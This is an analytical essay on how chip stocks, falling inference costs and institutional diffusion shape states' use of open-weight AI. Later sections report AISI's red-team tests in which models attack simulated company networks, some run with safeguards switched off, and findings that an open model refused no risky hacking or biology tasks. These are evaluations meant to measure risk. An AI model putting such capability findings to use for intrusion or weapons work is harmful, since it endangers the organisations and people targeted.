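at 6 times a year: 2.30 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 1.3 years, or 15 months

The delay depends on the logarithm of the gap, so a much larger gap adds little to it. If efficiency triples each year, going from ten times the chips to twenty adds less than eight months.

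The formula assumes that the job uses all of State A's chips, but few jobs do. A job that uses 30 per cent of them needs only three times as many chips as State B has, which cuts the delay from 25 months to 12 at the slower rate. If the job needs a tenth of State A's chips or less, State B can run it on the day the weights are released.

It also assumes that State B's stock of chips doesn't grow. If the stock doubles every year while efficiency triples, State B's capacity grows sixfold a year, which is one way to reach the 15-month figure. In the previous section's estimates, China's domestic stock grows from 1.8 million to 3 million H100-equivalents during 2026. With a threefold gain in efficiency, capacity would grow about fivefold that year, and at that rate a tenfold gap would take 17 months to close.

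The hardest assumption to defend is that the job stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A fixed budget therefore buys less top-level work every year, even as last year's level of performance gets cheaper. State B always needs about two years to match what State A can do today, and by then State A is doing something else. How much this matters depends on whether the earlier level of performance was good enough for the job.

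### How fast the price is falling

The speed of improvement is the other uncertain input. Estimates vary widely, mostly because researchers measure different things.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of a system at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. It also cites an Epoch AI study in which prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Those studies mostly tracked the price per token. Newer models often write many more tokens for each answer, so the price of a task can fall more slowly. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a task takes three times as many, the task is only about 3.3 times cheaper.

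Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to complete a test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offered the best value. They attribute their lower figure partly to counting tokens and partly to leaving out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. To estimate how much of the fall came from better methods, they looked only at open models, whose sellers compete on nearly equal terms and can't charge much above cost. After they divided out the falling price of chips, the cost still fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

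The highest recent estimate comes from the Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). It also measures the cost of reaching a given score, using the cheapest method available at each date on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004.

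There are reasons to expect the fall to be slower than 13-fold a year in future. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the study, reports a fall of 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent a quarter two years later. A tenfold gap closes in about six months at the first rate and eighteen at the second. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Epoch AI's own warning that laboratories can tune their models to particular tests without improving them as much on real work.

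*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the slowest fall in prices. It builds a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, matching about 21,000 posted prices to a single scale of model ability to estimate how the price of a token changed at constant ability. That price fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 per cent, but it didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. Most of the decline came in a few months when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano went on sale.

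Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but withdrew the result reported in the paper's first version. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months, and some of the resulting series showed the price rising while others showed it falling. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest ways to reach each score, so they can't be used to dispute Roodman's estimate. The comparison by Gundlach and colleagues is better evidence that tasks have become cheaper more slowly than tokens.

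The next table applies the delay formula to these rates for gaps of 7, 10 and 16. The best-supported estimate of the gap between the United States and China is 7.

| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | 7 times the chips | 10 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Zhu, price per token at equal ability | 46 months | 54 months | 65 months |
| 3 times | Gundlach and colleagues, better methods only | 21 months | 25 months | 30 months |
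| 6 times | the same, with a chip stock that doubles yearly | 13 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| 13 times | Roodman, cost of a fixed score | 9 months | 11 months | 13 months |

The middle rows are the most useful for a state that can't buy foreign chips. The 13-fold rate includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, which help customers but don't make existing chips work faster. Zhu's rate describes the average offer on the whole market, but a ministry with a fixed task would choose the cheapest model that can do it. Even among the cheapest listings for fairly capable models, Zhu found that prices per token fell only 37 to 57 per cent a year.

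How fast costs fall also depends on how demanding the task is. In the data from Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold per year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Work that only the best models can do becomes affordable quickly, while the cost of simple work, which is already low, changes little.

Whether progress depends on spending more each year also varies by task. About half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per question, but spending explained much less of the improvement in mathematics and software engineering. Similarly, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of task models could manage grew just as fast when it counted only tasks that a model could finish for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost, from a quarter down to a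 thirty-second. Part of the reason is that models still fail most long tasks and tend to succeed on the cheap ones.

### Who gets the savings

If the richer state improves faster, the delay grows. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide new methods into those that help at any scale and those that help disproportionately with a lot of compute. They were studying how models improve, but inference also has methods of both kinds. Any state can use low-precision weights on a single server, but spreading a model's experts over many chips helps only in a large, busy system.

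Leaders also keep some methods to themselves. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to develop hardware and algorithms that others can't copy. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the companies' newest models are also cheaper to run at any given level of capability. GPT-5.6 Luna is closed, so a state can buy answers from OpenAI at $0.0004 each but can't run the model on its own chips.

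Open models don't appear to be far behind on cost, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open models made up much of the list of best-value models at low and middle prices, and closed models led mainly at the highest scores. Costs fell only slightly faster for closed models than for open ones, and some of that difference probably came from competition cutting profit margins. In a 2026 brief, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE) expects the performance gap to narrow as well, because each extra dollar of training compute buys less improvement than the one before. That would make more jobs resemble the ones with a ceiling.

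### Older and scattered chips

Somala's second argument, which doesn't depend on China keeping any method secret, is that inference suits the chips China already has. A chip generating text uses only about 10 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, against 30 to 50 per cent in training, because it spends so much time waiting for data from memory. Every two years, chips' arithmetic speed has tripled while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6 times, so most of a newer chip's extra speed goes unused in inference. On this basis, Somala estimated that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 per cent of the inference performance of a current one.

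He also pointed to idle chips, which many Chinese firms had bought in 2023 to train their own models before giving up. An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, observed that many of the country's claimed clusters of 10,000 chips were really disconnected chips in different places. Training a large model on them is impractical, but each site can run an open model on its own.

Later measurements have weakened the case for older chips. The GB200 delivered only about 35 per cent of the GB300's output in the SemiAnalysis test, although the two are just half a generation apart, and the H200 delivered about a fortieth in the agent benchmark. DeepSeek's compressed cache also weakens the case, as Somala explains, because short and medium-length requests spend less time waiting for memory when the cache is small, so faster processors regain their advantage. He expected older chips to remain competitive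 on long texts, including agents' work, but long texts require the software to move large caches between machines, and scattered sites have slow connections or none.

Scattered chips remain useful for smaller models that fit on one server, and for work that isn't urgent, such as translating an archive overnight. Idle chips could also be used more. If China's chips are busy only 20 per cent of the time, as Corvino assumed, raising that to 40 per cent would double their output, which equals seven or eight months of efficiency gains if efficiency triples each year. A country can make that gain only once, and American operators with idle chips could make it too.

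## Does compute decide how fast a state puts AI to use?

If China's chips are busy only 20 per cent of the time, as Corvino assumed, many of them may simply lack work. A state's use of AI depends on its supply of compute and on the pace of integration, which determines how many tasks its firms and agencies are ready to give to a model. The lower of the two limits sets the amount of use:

instances at work = the smaller of (instances the chips can run) and (instances there is work for)

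State A and State B from the earlier example could run 12.7 million and 1.27 million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Suppose each has work for only one million copies at first, the amount of work doubles every year, and neither state gets more chips or more efficient models.

| Year | Copies each state has work for | At work in State A | At work in State B | State A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | none |
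| 1 | 2 million | 2 million | 1.27 million | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 4 million | 4 million | 1.27 million | 3.1 times |
| 3 | 8 million | 8 million | 1.27 million | 6.3 times |
| 4 | 16 million | 12.7 million | 1.27 million | 10 times |

State A's tenfold lead in chips makes no difference at the start and takes four years to have its full effect. Better chips and software would delay the full effect further, because both states would have more capacity to fill. A state that integrates AI faster can be ahead with fewer chips. If State A had work for only half a million copies in year 0, State B would be doing twice as much.

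A shortage of chips raises rents and leads to rationing, while a shortage of work for them leaves chips idle and lowers rents. In 2025, Chris Miller heard that AI chips were cheap to rent in China and suspected weak demand. By 2026 there was evidence of both shortages, often in the same country.

### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known argument that integration matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries rose above their rivals more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies than by inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread new machine tools more widely and trained more ordinary mechanical engineers, and it became the leading economy.

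Diffusion is slow because users have to reorganise their work. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Ding's ChinAI newsletter *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* recounts his finding that armed forces also took decades to electrify, and that the main effects came in communications, transport and logistics.

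Ding says that a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is good at innovation but poor at adoption. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), such a country is less likely to sustain its rise than one would expect from its inventions. The two abilities often go together because the country that pioneers a technology gets a head start in adopting it. Open weights weaken that link by giving everyone the invention at the same time. Ding's theory then predicts that states with the same model will diverge over a decade or more, and that the number of ordinary engineers who can put it to use will matter more than the number of chips.

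Ding thinks this favours the United States, where computer scientists work throughout the economy. He sees China as more focused on a few leading sectors, and according to ChinAI, China's rate of cloud adoption across all businesses is half the American rate. He and Heim both expect an American advantage but disagree about chip controls. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years to change national power, the controls achieve little in the meantime and push China to build its own chip industry.

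Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, make the opposite assumption, that a nation's total computing speed determines its power in AI. Their model of competition between states includes a skilled workforce, but only as a requirement for building and maintaining AI, and it has no measure of how many firms or agencies use AI. They present the model as a qualitative first step, so it can't show that Ding is wrong.

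In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic disputed Ding's timescale, claiming that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replied with the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor output, and their main job became designing the AI agents' working environment and feedback. Ding reasons that if three software engineers had to change their jobs this much, an army or a whole economy will take far longer to adapt.

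A reader of the newsletter objected that Ding doesn't take seriously how quickly AI may improve. The disagreement is about who does the work of integration. People had to rearrange factories around electric motors, but an agent may itself be able to connect databases, rewrite old software and test the result. If agents could do most of this work, a state with more chips could run more copies and finish integration sooner. The OpenAI example supports both sides, since agents wrote all the code but people still had to reorganise themselves around the agents. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said that his argument concerns long-run economic growth and has less bearing on other ways that AI could affect national security.

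### Where chips are the limit

Chips have run short mainly for customers who already use AI heavily. In the United States, the shortage became severe in early 2026, when coding agents spread. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that businesses and developers connecting to OpenAI's models used 15 billion tokens a minute in late March, up from 6 billion in October. Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, 48 per cent more than two months earlier. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised prices by more than 20 per cent and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

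OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up projects because it lacked compute. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for coding and business products. Anthropic began limiting use at peak hours and had repeated outages. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, the API that businesses use to reach its Claude models was available 98.95 per cent of the time over 90 days, compared with the 99.99 per cent that established cloud companies usually provide.

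Anthropic: 1.05% of 90 days ≈ 23 hours of failure

Usual standard: 0.01% of 90 days ≈ 13 minutes

The founder of the software company Retool preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of Anthropic's outages. A firm will hesitate to build its daily work around a service that fails for a whole day each quarter. Some outages, though not all, come from a lack of chips, so a shortage of compute can slow integration too.

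Chinese companies have reported tighter limits. Justin Lin, then leading Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. In July, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that Moonshot would probably need to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve millions of monthly users.

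DeepSeek's free service also became harder to use. In November 2026, Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* reported that some users had reached a daily limit in less than two hours, and that their maximum input had shrunk to about 40,000 characters. These reports came from users, and DeepSeek had announced no general policy.

The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* reports that prices rose in China as well. Tencent Cloud raised the price of its core models by more than 430 per cent in March 2026, and in June ByteDance charged twice as much for its new Doubao model as for the previous version. An analyst at the market research firm IDC attributed the cloud companies' increases to supply shortages, but Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, reports that developers also want better returns on their investments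 after a period of aggressive price cutting. Sales figures from the developer Zhipu AI help to separate the two explanations. Its prices rose 83 per cent in the first quarter, yet requests more than quadrupled, so its customers clearly had work for the models.

Some of China's compute shortage comes from poor organisation. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that advanced chips were scarce while some weaker ones sat underused, because software didn't run well on them and nobody matched them to customers. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," a Shanghai network executive says in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. The mismatches involve the type of chip, the time of day and the region. A government that fixed them would gain usable compute without importing anything.

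### Where institutions are the limit

Most firms aren't waiting for chips. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, about 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. At that rate, six percentage points a year, it would take almost five more years for half of American firms to use it, though new technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so it could happen sooner. OpenAI's business traffic, by contrast, grew two and a half times in under six months. The heaviest users want far more AI, and they are the ones chips mainly limit.

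A small firm needs hardly any compute to begin. If a plumbing company asks a model to draft a dozen 500-token letters a day, that takes about nine seconds of one GB300's time, at the rate SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

12 × 500 ÷ 687 ≈ 9 seconds

Large firms can pay for as many tokens as they like, but they also have trouble getting results from AI. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of surveyed firms that saw any effect on operating profit hardly changed, remaining below 40 per cent. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) found that the productivity gains needed to justify American investment in AI had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole.

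The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by around the end of the decade. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls these targets vague and hard to quantify. If an AI feature on a worker's phone counts, a factory could count towards the targets without changing how it makes its products.

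The plan has an administrative system behind it. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a Harvard researcher, describes how central instructions pass down to local governments, state investors fund companies that build applications, and large manufacturers such as BYD agree to take their robots. In December 2025, eight ministries issued a document setting goals for individual production processes in industries such as steel and shipbuilding. Chen argues that even the best model would not create such a system by itself. He also says the humanoid robots he studied still need much improvement, and most AI companies and investment are in a few rich cities.

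Measured AI adoption in China depends on whether researchers survey people or firms. *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?* (2026), a Slovenian news report based on CNN, gives the results of a Morgan Stanley survey. Zilan Qian's *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems* cites one by the University of Queensland and KPMG, an accounting firm.

| Measure | China | United States |
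|---|---|---|
| People who use AI at least weekly (Morgan Stanley, 2026) | 80% | 54% |
| People who use AI intentionally (Queensland and KPMG, 2025) | 88% | 48% |
| People willing to trust AI output and share information with it at work (same survey) | 73% | 52% |
| Businesses that use cloud computing (ChinAI) | half the US rate | twice China's rate |

A person can open a chatbot without changing anything else, but a firm usually needs digital records and software that a model can connect to before it can give the model much work. China is weak in both respects. According to ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud*, the country has almost no industry selling business software over the internet, and its cloud companies earn little from renting out compute. The Wire China's *Chinese AI Makes Its Sales Pitch* (2026) reported in February that adoption was still significantly lower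 than the hype suggested, despite large marketing campaigns by Alibaba and Tencent.

Qian also doubts that the survey answers show enthusiasm. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in state enterprises by the end of 1999, and she argues that people learned to treat adapting to disruption as the only permissible response. User counts include people who use AI out of fear of being left behind, so these counts are weak evidence that employers have found productive uses for it.

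In December 2026 Qian, by then a researcher at GovAI, published a broader objection in ChinaTalk. She lists diffusion among six areas in which Americans believe China is catching up or ahead, and says that many of these beliefs are ill-informed and that people mistake "ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and examples as the whole landscape". The AI Plus targets are ambitions, and a robot at BYD is an example. Reports that describe China as betting on deployment, such as JPMorganChase's, are strong evidence of what Beijing wants but much weaker evidence of what Chinese firms do. Her argument doesn't show that the United States is ahead in adoption, either. None of these figures comes from asking firms in both countries the same question, and the cloud rate measures only a condition for adopting AI.

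Token counts could avoid this problem because they record actual use, but those from ByteDance and OpenAI are hard to compare. ByteDance's Doubao models were handling 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. OpenAI's 15 billion a minute comes to about 22 trillion a day, roughly an eighth as many, but that figure leaves out its ChatGPT app, and the two counts are three months apart.

The number of tokens per task has also grown. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, said that an early chatbot exchange involved a few hundred Chinese characters and that the average in 2026 was more than 50,000 tokens. At 50,000 tokens each, 180 trillion tokens a day is 3.6 billion exchanges, or about two and a half for each person in China. At 500 tokens each, it would be a hundred times as many. A country's token count can therefore grow a hundredfold while its people ask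 the same number of questions, and a wasteful agent adds more to the total than an efficient one.

### Integration without the vendor's consent

Open weights let organisations use AI without sending their data to an outside company, which some refuse to do. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* reports that Chinese firms choose open models largely because they are cheap and can run privately. Some firms also alter the weights. The American search company Perplexity offered a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship, according to ChinAI.

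Firms therefore mix models, according to Rhodium. They send difficult work to the best closed models, run cheaper open ones for routine tasks, and keep sensitive work on their own machines. Such a firm can start using AI on its private data at once, but it still has to connect the model to that data, which Sinocities identifies as a major obstacle in China.

Private copies use chips badly, though. Suppose a thousand firms each run a model on their own eight-chip server and have an average of 20 conversations going at once. They need 8,000 chips. A shared service handling 51 conversations per chip, as DeepSeek's did, would need about 400:

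1,000 × 20 ÷ 51 ≈ 392

A country where firms don't trust cloud providers can need twenty times as many chips for the same work. Open weights let these firms integrate AI faster but worsen the country's chip shortage. A state with plenty of chips can tolerate the waste, but a state with few might gain more from a cloud service its firms trust than from another shipment of hardware.

### Armed forces and agencies

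Government offices can adopt AI quickly when the weights are public. In February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1, the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI digital employees" built on DeepSeek's models to help with administrative work. Futian is one of China's richest districts, so this example doesn't show how quickly an average district would adopt AI.

Secret work is harder because the chips have to be inside secure facilities. A ministry can't rent a commercial data centre for an hour to analyse intelligence, and it can't lend its own chips out at night. If three million military staff had accounts for office work and 5 per cent used them at any moment, the 150,000 copies of the model would need about 6,000 GB300s, at 25 copies per chip. Many states could buy that many. Searching all the video and intercepted messages that a large intelligence service collects would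 take far more chips.

The United States is building for the larger kind of use. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centres for American government customers, including for secret and top-secret work, with almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that is enough for about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips inside China. Secret networks can benefit from a national lead in chips only after someone builds data centres for them, and Amazon planned to start construction in 2026, so little of this capacity will help the government for some time.

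Approval has taken longer than the technology requires. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that in May 2024, nearly fourteen months later, Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies a version on a network cut off from the internet, and that the agencies still had to test and accredit it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make new models available within 30 days of their public release. If the department can do it, that would cut the wait by more than 90% without more chips.

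Wider use began in the meantime. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered Google's Gemini to about three million staff for unclassified work. These figures describe access and don't show how many people changed the way they work.

A dispute in early 2026 showed how a vendor's terms can interrupt integration. Anthropic, whose models were already running on classified networks, refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* recounts that the government designated the company a supply chain risk and excluded it from contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March. President Trump gave the military six months to stop using its models. Units that had built their work around Claude would have to connect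 and test a replacement.

With open weights, the developer has no terms to enforce in this way. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* adds that the government no longer depends on the vendor's finances or on security clearances for the vendor's staff. The paper argues strongly for this view but says little about the obstacles that remain. Security officers must still test the model, engineers must connect it to secret databases, and a government can ban an open model as easily as a closed one. Many of the strongest open models are also Chinese, which probably rules them out for much American military work, while China's armed forces can use them without that worry.

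Some evidence suggests that Chinese military bodies want to use models with public weights. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it found a dozen tenders from such bodies that year mentioning DeepSeek, and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows that an office wants a product, and Reuters could not establish which of the systems it described were in use. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted Meta's Llama, an American open model, to answer questions about military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised but had no way to take the weights back.

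Ding doubts that China turns such access into an advantage. In ChinAI, he writes that the US military probably leads the world in using private firms to adopt cloud computing, and that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industries. If he is right, Chinese units will get the models early and integrate them slowly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts a classified branch of AI, built on different data, whose abilities outsiders can't measure, so any such comparison calls for caution.

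Units in the field face a different constraint because they often lose their connection. A copy of a model writing 27 tokens a second sends less than one kilobit of text per second, while a compressed video feed of four megabits per second needs more than four thousand times as much capacity. A unit with a weak radio link can exchange written questions and answers with a distant data centre, but it may not be able to send the drone footage it wants to ask about. If an enemy jams the link, the unit cannot use the data centre at all.

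Open weights let a military unit carry the model with it. The equipment has to fit in a vehicle and run on its power supply, so the model is usually small and reasons less well on hard problems. The number of units that can do this depends on how many rugged computers the army buys, how often it can update the models on them, and whether soldiers have trained with them before the communications link fails. The national stock of data-centre chips has little effect on that number.

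## Which uses need only a few copies?

A national stock of chips hardly affects an army unit that carries its own model, and the same is true of some other users. A state's uses of AI differ in how much computation they need before they are useful. A single-answer use, such as proving a theorem, needs only one good result, while the value of a coverage use, such as translating every intercepted message, grows with the share of the work the state completes.

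The table applies the speeds that SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 chips (27 tokens a second per copy and 687 per chip) to five invented workloads.

| Use | Workload | Copies at once | GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving one theorem | one agent for up to three days | 1 | 8 |
| Judging whether a rival is preparing for war | 100 copies read the same file separately | 100 | 8 |
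| Translating intercepted messages | 100 million a day, 500 tokens each | 21,400 | 840 |
| Translating and analysing them | ten times as many tokens per message | 214,000 | 8,400 |
| Assisting a civil service | one million staff, each with a copy that never stops | 1 million | 39,300 |

The two smallest workloads would keep only a few chips busy, and any state can afford a standard server, which has eight. Analysing the messages and assisting the civil service would together take 47,700 chips, which is nearly all of the 50,000 that State B uses for inference but less than a tenth of State A's 500,000. Plain translation takes only 840 chips, so a state of modest means could run even some coverage uses. Audio and video would take more chips.

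Some uses that need only one answer still depend on how much material a state can process beforehand. A hundred copies judging a rival's intentions can read only what has been collected and translated, and if the state processes only a tenth of the traffic, they may never see the crucial message. Nobody can check the judgement at the time, so a thousand copies would probably do little better than a hundred.

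The cost of a single answer also depends on whether the state needs to solve a particular problem. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the Erdős problems for $218, which would be enough for a state that wanted any new proof. Most of the others remained unsolved at every budget Epoch AI tried.

### Ord's point about misuse

In GovAI's version of his paper, Ord describes an exception to his argument that extra inference makes open or stolen weights less valuable. Someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can spend heavily on inference for each one. His example is an actor seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. If performance rises with inference, more models, including weaker public ones, can reach the level such an actor needs.

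Ord suggests that an actor might raise inference 100,000-fold on a small fraction of tasks. If an ordinary task keeps one copy busy for a minute, the enlarged task takes 100,000 copy-minutes:

100,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,667 hours for one copy

1,667 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.7 hours for a thousand copies, on about 40 GB300 chips

A state that used this much compute on each of a million tasks a day would need about 69 million copies running around the clock, over five times as many as State A can run. A small group could do one such task in an afternoon.

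This assumes that the work divides neatly among the copies and that the model keeps improving over the whole range. In practice the gains often level off, and they are largest when answers can be checked quickly. That is possible in software, where an attack either works or fails, but in much of biology checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory.

Ord also points out that inference, unlike training, can run at many small sites, so he expects monitoring of data centres, checks on cloud customers and chip export controls to do less to limit the spread of AI. The American lead in chips may therefore do little to deny others single-answer uses.

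### What hacking tests show

Hacking provides the best evidence on single-answer uses because government institutes test it directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

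AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also did little to tune the open models, so they may be slightly better than their results suggest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months, using Epoch AI's index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, which is a reason to doubt that the gap is still shrinking.

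The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are the developers' list prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the actual cost of the computation may differ. A state that needs only one result could easily afford even the highest of these prices.

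On the hardest work, the quality of the model mattered more than its cost. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which had completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 also attempted 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. K3 never took control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A model with a 2 per cent success rate would still have no successes in 41 tries about 44 per cent of the time, so a patient actor might do better with K3 than this result suggests, but K3 would still be far behind the closed models.

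In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A state would probably have failed this test even with a thousand copies of Sol, but with one copy of Astra it would have needed less than a day or two to succeed.

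All three models are closed, and AISI tested them with their safeguards switched off, so the public can't buy this performance. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag by four to six months.

A model's refusals would then offer little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it was given. Developers of open models also can't monitor or ban their users.

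Zero Energy still differs from a real target because it was small, had no human defenders and used no cloud services. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI told readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a different set-up might have got more out of the models.

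### Biology

The evidence for Ord's own example is weaker. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. But a person still has to do the physical work. A randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026 tested whether mid-2025 models helped novices with laboratory biology and found no significant uplift on its main measure.

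A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the models gave no help, and newer models may help more. By October 2026 there seemed to be no comparable laboratory trial of that year's models. Even so, laboratory work differs from hacking. In AISI's simulated networks a model carried out the whole task itself, so a better answer led directly to a better result. In a laboratory a person has to follow the model's instructions, and a hundred times more reasoning can improve those instructions without improving the person's skill.

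### One success against full coverage

An attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything, so attack looks like a single-answer use and defence like a coverage use. If so, a large stock of chips should help defenders more than attackers.

Suppose a state wants to test the defences of 100,000 organisations every week, and each test costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy:

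100,000 × 52 × $168 ≈ $870 million a year

An attacker who targets one organisation pays $168. Concentrating compute on one target also offsets an opponent's lead in chips. If State B uses all its hacking compute against one of State A's organisations, and State A spreads ten times as much evenly across all 100,000, State B uses 10,000 times as much compute for the attack as the target has for its defence.

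The defender also has to be very thorough. If the defender has repaired a share c of all weaknesses and an attacker independently finds k weaknesses, the chance that at least one of the attacker's finds is still open is 1 − c^k.

| Share already repaired | Attacker finds 10 | Attacker finds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

A defender who repairs 90 per cent of the weaknesses is still exposed, even to a weak attacker. If the attacker searches ten times as productively, the defender has to cut the number of open weaknesses to a tenth to keep the risk the same. A large stock of chips would help a defender do this.

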